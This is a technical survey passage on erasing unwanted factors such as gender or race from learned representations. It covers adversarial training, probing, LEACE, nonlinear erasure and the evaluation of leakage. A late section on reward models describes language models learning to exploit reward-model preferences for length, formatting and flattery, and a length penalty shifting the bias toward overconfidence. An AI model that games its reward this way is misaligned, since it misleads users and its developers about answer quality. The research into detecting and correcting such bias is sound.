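Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *PASS* for six adversarial methods that alter a person's data before the person shares it. The data came from motion sensors, and the methods had to hide the wearer's gender and identity but preserve the activity, such as walking. Their measure, normalised accuracy gain, rises with a classifier's accuracy. For gender, it was between 0% and 18% for the training adversaries and between 56% and 66% for new attackers. For identity, it was at most 7% for the training adversaries and between 31% and 50% for new attackers. One of the six methods, BDQ, uses a confusion loss, which trains the encoder to make the adversary uncertain instead of wrong, so this kind of loss does not prevent the problem.

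The largest test is *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), which covers eight methods and six datasets about people, including census, credit and criminal justice records. For each combination of method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues split the data in 15 ways, tuned the model and then trained it at 11 penalty weights. They attacked every resulting representation with software that tries many kinds of classifier and tunes each one. In total, they fitted models about 225,000 times and ran about 110,000 fits for the attacks.

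At high penalty weights, the attackers did about as well as chance against methods that add noise to the representation or round it to a few values. They stayed well above chance at many or all weights against the four deterministic methods that keep precise values, including gradient reversal and one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Some of these four still treated the groups similarly in their decisions. On the criminal justice data, gradient reversal gave the best combination of accuracy and fair decisions even though its representation leaked group information. Similar decisions for two groups are therefore not evidence that the groups are indistinguishable in z.

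Cerrato and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem. If every layer of an encoder is one-to-one, x and z determine each other. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions then gives I(z;s) = I(x;s), so the encoder has removed no information about s. Activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid are one-to-one. An encoder that uses them can squeeze the two groups very close together, which makes them harder for an attacker to tell apart, but with exact arithmetic an attacker could always stretch them apart again.

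The theorem is weaker than the "impossibility" Cerrato and colleagues call it, because it also requires the weights to be one-to-one. An encoder can destroy a feature by giving it a weight of exactly zero. With a finite dataset and typical weights, however, two different inputs almost never end up at exactly the same point, so gradient training rarely removes information completely. The theorem does not cover noise, rounding or the ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero. But the gradient reversal method still leaked information when Cerrato and colleagues gave it ReLU activations.

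### A limit that covers every attacker

One class of methods can provide an upper bound on leakage. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, used fair normalizing flows, which encode each group with its own invertible network. If the distribution of the inputs is known, the distribution of z in each group can then be computed exactly. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. No attacker can have a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two groups, above:

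(1 + TV) / 2

If the total variation distance is 0.1, even the best possible attacker is right only 55% of the time. This guarantee depends on how well the model of the input distribution fits the real data, and the encoder needs to know each person's group.

Parikh and colleagues also attacked the representations with logistic regression, boosted decision trees and three neural networks. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that an attacker gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. On five datasets of personal records, the best attacker's AUROC was 0.63 to 0.93 after ordinary training and 0.52 to 0.58 after the strongest removal. On chest X-rays, it fell from 0.98 to between 0.62 and 0.64. No removal method achieved exact independence on any dataset.

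The attack has to match the kind of independence the engineer wants. On the Adult census records, the best attacker predicted sex with an AUROC of only 0.58 over the whole population, but 0.85 among people with the same income label. Against a flow trained for independence within each income class, the AUROC was 0.62 overall and 0.55 within classes. An engineer who needs independence given the label but runs only the overall attack would choose the wrong encoder.

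Parikh and colleagues add that an attacker performing above chance is not in itself evidence of harm. If a disease is more common in one group, any feature that reveals the disease also reveals something about the group.

### Probes that use the wrong feature

Researchers also use attackers, usually called probes in this setting, to find out what a representation encodes. A probe that successfully predicts gender may be using features for something correlated with gender, such as profession, so its success does not by itself show that the representation contains features caused by gender.

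Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the gender feature alone predicts gender perfectly. Their proof concerns linear classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example. Suppose the representation has one feature for gender and one for profession, and the data contain four kinds of people:

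| Gender | Gender feature | Profession feature |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 1 |
| Man | −1 | −1 |
| Woman | 3 | −1 |
| Man | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the gender feature makes no mistakes and has a margin of 1. A probe that gives the gender and profession features equal weight also makes no mistakes, but its margin is √2 ≈ 1.41. Adding the profession feature moves the two closest examples farther from the boundary, and the others are far enough away that they don't reduce the margin. Max-margin training therefore selects the equal-weight probe, and logistic regression on separable data approaches the same solution if it trains for long enough.

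The same weakness affects adversarial training, because the adversary is itself a probe. In one experiment, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted factor was the presence of negation words such as "never". After adversarial training, a probe's accuracy at detecting negation fell only to about the proportion of examples in which negation and contradiction agreed, rather than to 50%. A representation that encoded only whether the sentences contradict each other would allow this accuracy, because a probe could guess negation from contradiction. But a representation that also encodes negation directly can give the same accuracy, so the probe cannot distinguish the two.

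Training and testing the probe only on examples with the same task label removes this ambiguity for the label itself. Kumar and colleagues also propose a sanity check for removal methods, in which the method is applied to a classifier that does not use the unwanted factor, and the classifier is then tested to confirm that it still does not use it. Adversarial training failed this check because it made such a classifier depend on the factor.

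### A protocol for attacking a representation

The following procedure avoids most of these problems:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute z for examples that neither the encoder nor its adversary used in training. Divide them into training, validation and test sets. If the factor is a property of a person, put each person's examples in only one set, or the attacker may recognise the person and recall the label.
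2. Balance the unwanted factor within each value of the task label. If race and sentiment agree in 80% of tweets, an attacker that knows only the sentiment is right about race 80% of the time.
3. Rescale each coordinate to variance 1, so that the attacker does not overlook a factor that the encoder has only made small.
4. Train several kinds of attacker, such as logistic regression, boosted trees and neural networks of different depths, each with several seeds. Select the best on the validation set and report its result on the test set.
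5. Increase the attacker's training data. If its accuracy is still rising at the largest size, the result underestimates the leakage.
6. Run the same attackers on shuffled labels, on the raw inputs and on an encoder trained without the penalty.
7. Predict the wanted factor from the same frozen representation.

The attacker's depth can affect the result of the fourth step. In *FairNVT* (2026), which presents a method for image classifiers, attackers with extra hidden layers recovered more of the sensitive attribute than simpler ones did.

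The comparisons in the sixth step are needed to interpret an attacker's accuracy. A network trained directly on the tweets predicted race with 83.9% accuracy and age with 64.8%. After adversarial training, attackers predicted race with 56.0% accuracy on the emoji task and age with 57.3%. Although these two accuracies are similar, the attackers achieved 18% of the directly trained network's improvement over guessing for race and 49% for age. If attackers also fail on the raw inputs, their failure on z is not evidence about the encoder.

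Sample size limits how small a leak the test can detect. With 10,000 balanced test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 0.5 percentage points, so 56% is clearly above chance. With 100 examples, the standard error is 5 points, and 56% could easily be luck.

The last step is necessary because an encoder that outputs a constant defeats every attacker. Comparisons of methods should also include the result of this step alongside the leakage. For instance, Parikh and colleagues' strongest removal lowered task AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 on the personal records.

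### Swapping blocks and changing one factor

When both blocks of a representation are kept, swapping them between recordings can show whether each controls its own factor, as Guta and colleagues did. For example, if Ben's speaker block replaces Ana's in a recording of her greeting and the output still sounds like Ana, the word block carries information about her voice and the decoder uses it.

Classifiers trained on real recordings can evaluate the results automatically, but decoding may lower their accuracy even without a swap. Testing them on some decoded, unswapped recordings shows how large this effect is. The test should also include rare combinations, such as Ana asking the question, because a decoder that infers the voice from the words would get the common ones right.

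A successful swap does not rule out leakage. If Ana's word block contains a trace of her identity, the decoder may ignore it because the speaker block gives the identity more clearly. The swapped recording then sounds like Ben, but an attacker can still identify Ana from the word block. A successful swap is therefore enough for voice conversion but not for privacy.

With a simulator or controlled recordings, engineers can also change one factor at a time and measure how far each coordinate moves. To compute the interventional robustness score, they hold a coordinate's own factor fixed and find the largest shift caused by changing the other factors. If the coordinate for size moves by at most 0.3 when the other factors change and by at most 2.0 when all factors may change, the score is 1 − 0.3/2.0 = 0.85. Locatello and colleagues found that this score agreed poorly with other separation scores,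 so a representation that scores high on it may still do poorly on the others.

Another test changes how often the factors occur together, as Funke and colleagues did when they reversed the correlation between neighbouring digits. If no such data are available, accuracy on the rare combinations gives similar information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma compare it with the accuracy of a clean classifier, trained on examples that all have the same value of the unwanted factor:

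spuriousness = | 1 − accuracy on rare combinations / clean accuracy on rare combinations |

A model with 60% accuracy scores 0.25 if a clean model has 80%. The score measures whether the classifier uses the factor, which an attack on z cannot show because a factor can be present in z without affecting any prediction. Adversarial training lowered the score on the sentence task but left it well above zero, and it did not lower the score significantly on two Twitter datasets.

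### The DCI and SAP scores

If every factor has labels, a score such as DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) can summarise how the coordinates relate to the factors. To compute it, researchers train a model, usually boosted trees, to predict each factor from all the coordinates, and record how important each coordinate was for predicting each factor.

- Disentanglement is high if each coordinate matters for only one factor. For each coordinate, it is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across factors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average gives more weight to the more important coordinates.
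- Completeness is high if each factor depends on only one coordinate. It applies the same formula to the importance of the coordinates for each factor.
- Informativeness is the accuracy, or error, of the predictions.

With two factors, a coordinate whose importance is 90% for size and 10% for position has a disentanglement score of 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53, so a little mixing lowers the score considerably.

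The SAP score measures how much better the best coordinate predicts each factor than the second-best coordinate does. Like the mutual information gap (MIG), it does not penalise a coordinate that mixes several factors. The next table shows the ideal scores for two representations of images in which size and position are independent and have equal variance.

| Representation | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | SAP |
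|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is size plus position, the other is noise | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two coordinates copy size, two copy position | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The representation that mixes the factors completely gets the best SAP score, 0.5, because its mixed coordinate explains half the variance of each factor. Metrics can also rank trained models differently. Locatello and colleagues show two models of Shapes3D that look about equally well separated. Their MIG scores are 0.66 and 0.33, but their DCI disentanglement scores are 0.77 and 0.94, which reverses the order.

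DCI's importance values show which coordinates the trees used, not everything the coordinates contain. If two coordinates are exact copies, the trees may use only one, and the completeness score then doesn't reflect the duplication. If size and position are correlated in the test data, the trees can use the position coordinate to predict size, just as a probe for gender can use profession. Computing DCI on data in which the factors are independent avoids this error.

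Locatello and colleagues found that models often ranked differently depending on whether they were scored with decision trees, MI or the linear classifiers behind SAP. They recommend using the DCI formula with importance values from trees or MI, ideally both. The scores were stable with 10,000 labelled examples but much less stable with 100.

All these scores treat coordinates individually, so completeness, SAP and the MIG penalise a speaker block that encodes a voice in 20 coordinates. For a representation divided into blocks, engineers should sum the importance values within each block before computing DCI.

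## Removing a factor from a trained language model

Retraining a large language model to remove each unwanted factor would cost too much. Engineers can instead fine-tune the model briefly with a dependence penalty or an adversary, or leave the model unchanged and edit its representations. The second approach is called concept erasure. Engineers collect representations x with labels for the factor, fit a function r once, then use r(x) in place of x. They can also apply the edit between two layers, so that later layers receive the edited values.

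### Repeated projection

Early methods for erasing a factor were linear. A linear classifier predicts the factor from a weighted sum w·x, where x is the model's representation, so subtracting the component of x along w makes that classifier useless. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) trains such a classifier, removes its direction from x, and repeats this on the result until new classifiers can't predict the factor.

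Suppose two coordinates represent a person's biography, and four kinds of people are equally common:

| Person | Original | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, teacher | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, surgeon | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Man, teacher | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The classifier with the largest margin uses the difference between the coordinates, which is 1 for women and −1 for men. Removing that direction leaves the women's average at (0.5, 0.5) and the men's at (−0.5, −0.5), so a linear classifier can still predict gender better than guessing. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which also removes the information about profession.

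R-LACE (2022) replaced the repeated rounds with a game. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes the two players as a linear classifier trained to recover the factor and a linear edit that can remove only a limited number of dimensions to prevent this.

### Why zero covariance is enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed that neither the rounds nor the game is necessary. A formula gives the smallest edit that defeats linear classifiers. Let Zⱼ be 1 for examples with label j and 0 for all others. Then:

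Cov(xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(j) ( E[xᵢ | j] − E[xᵢ] )

All these covariances are therefore zero exactly when every group has the same mean representation. In that case, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess:

1. A linear classifier computes a score Wx + b, and the usual losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex functions of this score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in a group is at least the loss at the group's average score.
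2. If the groups have the same mean, they also have the same average score.
3. The classifier's loss is therefore at least that of a classifier that ignores x and always outputs this score.

If the means differ, a classifier trained with cross-entropy can do better than a constant guess by giving some weight to the direction in which they differ.

Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared distance between x and r(x). For two groups whose means differ by δ, with overall mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is:

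r(x) = x − δ · [ δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ] / [ δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ]

For the four biographies, μ = 0, Σ = [2, 1; 1, 1] and δ = (2, 0). The formula simplifies to r(x) = (x₂, x₂), which replaces the first coordinate with the value that the second one predicts. The points for women and men now coincide, and the profession is intact. This moves the points by a mean squared distance of 1. Setting the first coordinate to zero would also make the means equal, but would move the points by a mean squared distance of 2. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the common practice of deleting a concept's direction from a model's activations is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have mean zero and uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance. The four biographies don't meet this condition.

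### Linear erasure in language models

Belrose and colleagues removed gender from the representations of BERT, an early language model, on a dataset of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result but took about 100 times as long, and INLP did not reach it with a small edit. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the team retrained the classifier on the edited representations, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158.

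INLP did more damage when the factor had many values. To remove each word's part of speech, which had 18 possible tags, INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tag more accurately than by always choosing the most common one. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions for the same task.

Because LEACE changes so little, Belrose and colleagues could apply it to every layer of a model. They fitted it to the layers in order, each time using activations that had already passed through the earlier edits, because editing one layer changes the inputs to all later ones. The table shows how much error the LLaMA models made in predicting text, in bits per byte, after part-of-speech information was removed. SAL is an earlier linear method that does not adjust for correlations between coordinates.

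| Edit | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.84 | 1.96 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.26 | 3.16 |

Removing random directions had no visible effect, so the models depend heavily on part of speech. With SAL, the models did worse than a predictor that uses only word frequencies, which scores 2.90. Using SAL alone would have led to overestimating the importance of part of speech, because SAL also removed other useful information.

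Sparse autoencoders, like the one in Guta and colleagues' voice experiment, can also remove a factor. They split a model's activations into many units, and a researcher can switch off those that seem to represent the factor. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applied both methods to known physical quantities in a network that classifies particle jets. Individual units differed between training runs, and switching off one at a time had little effect, so the study switched off groups of units that matched a quantity. LEACE doesn't require this matching because it starts from the labels.

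### What a nonlinear classifier can still read

Suppose group A has the representations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and group B has (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. This is the XOR pattern. Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, so the representation still contains the full bit of information about the group. An attacker with one hidden layer can learn this rule, and so can the later layers of a language model.

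The straight-line rule "group A if the coordinates add up to more than 1" classifies three of the four points correctly. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns convex losses rather than accuracy. Logistic regression trained on these points gives each a probability of 50%.

An engineer could add the product as a third coordinate and apply LEACE again. Several methods do this with a kernel, which adds many nonlinear features at once. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this stops only attackers that are linear in those features.

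### Erasure in the population and within a class

Linear erasure can also leave a factor readable among examples with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a yes-or-no task label y and a yes-or-no factor d are associated, any edit that makes the means of the two d groups equal both overall and within each class of y also removes all linear information about y. The argument from *The Pokémon Theorem* also proves this, with group means in place of whole distributions.

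LEACE makes the means for women and men equal across all professions combined, so a profession classifier trained on its output can still use differences between women and men in the same profession. This may be why the difference in recognition rates returned after retraining. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that also preserves the covariance with the task label, has the same limitation.

He and colleagues tested image models on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, and in all four models, information about the factor remained within classes after LEACE. In chest X-rays, they tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. An attacker using the edited representations was worse at predicting the tube than one who knew only the diagnosis. That would normally suggest success, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the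 same diagnosis. Their own version, TC-LEACE, makes the means equal within each class. It recovered most of the task accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, without leaking much more within classes, but it does not hide what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

### Nonlinear erasure

Akbari and colleagues measured how much information about gender and race remains after earlier nonlinear removal methods are applied. They edited BERT representations of biographies and tweets, then tested whether several nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender or race. On representations from fine-tuned versions of BERT, the classifiers were still 12 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier method. The methods compared included *Adversarial Scrubbing*, which fine-tunes the language model against an adversary, so even access to the whole model was not enough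 to remove the information.

The Obliviator method trains a sequence of small encoders. Each one lowers the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between its output and the unwanted factor, while keeping the output's HSIC high with the original representation and, if there is one, the task label. Between encoders, another step searches for functions of the output that are strongly related to the useful information but uncorrelated with the factor. The attackers' accuracy at predicting the factor fell to about chance on all three tasks.

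When Obliviator had the task labels, it removed race from the tweets with little loss of accuracy on the two tweet tasks. The loss was larger without the labels, and also when race and sentiment were correlated in the training tweets. With profession labels, Obliviator erased gender from the representations of a newer model, DeepSeek 7B, with only a small loss of accuracy in predicting professions. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the loss reflects how a model has mixed the two factors and not necessarily a link between them in the world. This can be only part of the explanation, because the limit on prediction rates applies to every representation that hides gender, however well the model separates the factors.

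Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective. An encoder computes z from x, and a decoder reconstructs x from z and the label d:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ HSIC(z, d)

The identity that Moyer and colleagues used explains the reconstruction term. If z is independent of d, it gives:

I(z;x) = H(x|d) − H(x|z,d)

H(x|d) depends only on the data, so the encoder keeps the most information about x when the decoder can reconstruct x perfectly from z and d. Obliviator instead rewards a high HSIC between z and x, which does not measure how much information z keeps. For example, multiplying z by a small number leaves its mutual information with x unchanged but lowers the HSIC.

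The table compares the two methods on the biographies when attackers predict gender about equally well from either method's output. Obliviator's range covers its versions without and with profession labels. Simai and colleagues' method does not use these labels.

| Language model | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
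| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Chance is about 56% for BERT. In this comparison, another team tested Obliviator and confirmed that it can hide gender almost completely on BERT, but it also removes considerable information about the profession. The LLaMA result keeps the most information about the profession partly because it hides gender less well.

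The theory shows that perfect reconstruction and exact independence would be enough, but not that training achieves either. It also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the factor. In the biographies, the share of women varies between professions, so this assumption fails if the profession is worth keeping. Simai and colleagues simulated such a failure with three useful quantities, one of them increasingly tied to the factor. As the tie strengthened, the encoder gradually lost that quantity but kept the other two, and the factor stayed hidden throughout.

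The same decoder can change a factor instead of erasing it. Simai and colleagues used it to make Qwen2.5 7B less toxic. They decoded each activation as non-toxic and as toxic, subtracted the toxic version from the non-toxic one, and added the difference to the activation. At normal strength, a toxicity score for the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 3.81. At triple strength, toxicity fell to 0.018, but perplexity rose to 6.86, about twice its original value, and the text strayed further from the prompt's topic.

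Another method, LEOPARD, uses a projection to make the groups' distributions match, and sets the strength of the erasure by the number of dimensions it keeps. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, found that the standard version struggles to remove strong linear signals unless it keeps few dimensions, so a nonlinear objective doesn't automatically remove linear signals.

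### How much information can survive

By the same identity, a representation that hides d perfectly can keep at most H(x|d) bits about x. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies when an eraser can reach this limit. Suppose half of the people in a dataset are women, half of each sex are surgeons and the rest are teachers, and x records only sex and profession. If d is sex, an eraser can give every surgeon the code a and every teacher the code b, which keeps the maximum of 1 bit.

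An eraser that gives the code *a* to female surgeons and male teachers also keeps 1 bit and hides sex perfectly, but nobody can infer a person's profession from its output without knowing their sex. Keeping the maximum information therefore doesn't guarantee a useful representation, for the same reason that domain alignment can swap classes. Simai and colleagues need an extra assumption in their proof about changing a factor to rule out such swaps.

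Now suppose that 80% of the men are surgeons, compared with 50% of the women. The limit drops to 0.86 bits. An eraser that gives each kind of person a single code can then keep nothing, because no grouping except a constant is equally common in both sexes. The paper uses random codes for such cases and states that they cannot reach the limit. In this example, however, three codes are enough:

| Person | Code a | Code b | Code c |
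|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | 100% | – | – |
| Woman, teacher | – | 60% | 40% |
| Man, surgeon | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
| Man, teacher | – | – | 100% |

The codes occur in 50%, 30% and 20% of cases in both sexes, so they are independent of sex. Anyone who also knows the sex can determine the profession from the code, so the codes keep all 0.86 bits. Someone who doesn't know the sex can still predict the profession with 85% accuracy, the maximum under the inequality on prediction rates.

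In the paper's simulations, INLP and LEACE kept much of the useful information but left the factor recoverable, while two nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, hid the factor but lost most of the useful information. The paper's own eraser hid the factor and, when the groups had equal distributions, kept as much useful information as the limit allows. It requires those distributions as input, and they are hard to estimate for real text representations with thousands of dimensions.

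### Reward models that ignore length and style

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses by training on people's choices between pairs of them. People often choose the longer or more heavily formatted response, so the reward model may learn to reward length or formatting, and the language model then produces longer or more heavily formatted responses.

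Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as a reward model with a mutual-information (MI) penalty. Their method, DIR, takes the difference between the model's last hidden states for the two responses in a pair. A small classifier predicts from this difference which response is longer, and DIR adds the CLUB estimate of the MI between the difference and the length label to the usual ranking loss.

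| Factor | Measure | Ordinary training | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation between length and score | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Bold type | How often the bold version of a response wins (ideal: 50%) | 89.0% | 51.2% |
| Lists | How often the list version wins (ideal: 50%) | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Flattery | Accuracy when the worse response starts by agreeing with the user | 82.6% | 88.6% |

The preference for formatting almost disappeared. Li and colleagues had created it by adding a few pairs in which the formatted version won for no reason, so it had little to do with quality. Length remained strongly correlated with the score. Part of this correlation may be justified, since containing more can make a longer answer better. None of these measures shows whether the hidden states still reveal the factor. Testing that would require training a new attacker on the frozen model.

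Li and colleagues then trained a language model with the length-penalised reward model. It averaged 66.2% accuracy on nine benchmarks, against 62.8% for the baseline, and its answers on another benchmark were shorter, at 679 tokens instead of 754. About three quarters of the accuracy gain came from one test of factual knowledge, TriviaQA. Accuracy on a reading test fell from 66.5% to 62.0%. The simpler remedy of subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token lowered the average to 61.4%.

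*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) penalises correlation instead of MI. It fits a second model to the length bias, then trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that model's predictions, alternating between the two every eight steps. This can capture a curved relationship between length and reward, which a plain correlation with length would miss. *HARVE* (2026) edits only the final layer of a finished reward model, without training. It found that cues about presentation occupy several directions in the model, so removing a single direction is unlikely to be enough.

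### Bias that moves to another factor

A reward model can pass tests for one bias and still cause a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Neither side effect appeared without the penalty.

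They explain this with the simplest way of removing a bias, which is to estimate how strongly the reward depends on length in a set of test responses and subtract that part:

new reward = old reward − g × length

The new reward is constructed to have no linear dependence on length in the test responses, and its dependence on every other feature is unchanged. The language model then learns to write different responses, which can have more of the other features that the reward model favours, such as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed only on the original test responses can distinguish a bias that was removed from one that moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known.

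Confirming the separation therefore requires training a language model on the new reward, or at least using the reward to select responses, and then measuring several features of the result. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on removing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to confirm success.

### Probes that work across datasets

Researchers also want probes that recognise a property, such as whether a statement is true, in any dataset. One approach would be to penalise information that reveals which dataset an example came from. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) obtained good results without such a penalty, using linear probes trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for five types of truth also worked on each other's data, but a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUROC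 of about 0.28 on those five types, which means it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so there is a direction that works for all of them, even though training on one dataset may not find it. As in DomainBed, plain training on pooled data is a strong baseline that any invariance penalty should have to beat. A probe that does well on the pooled datasets may still fail on a new kind of lie, so the comparison should include a dataset that neither method was trained on.
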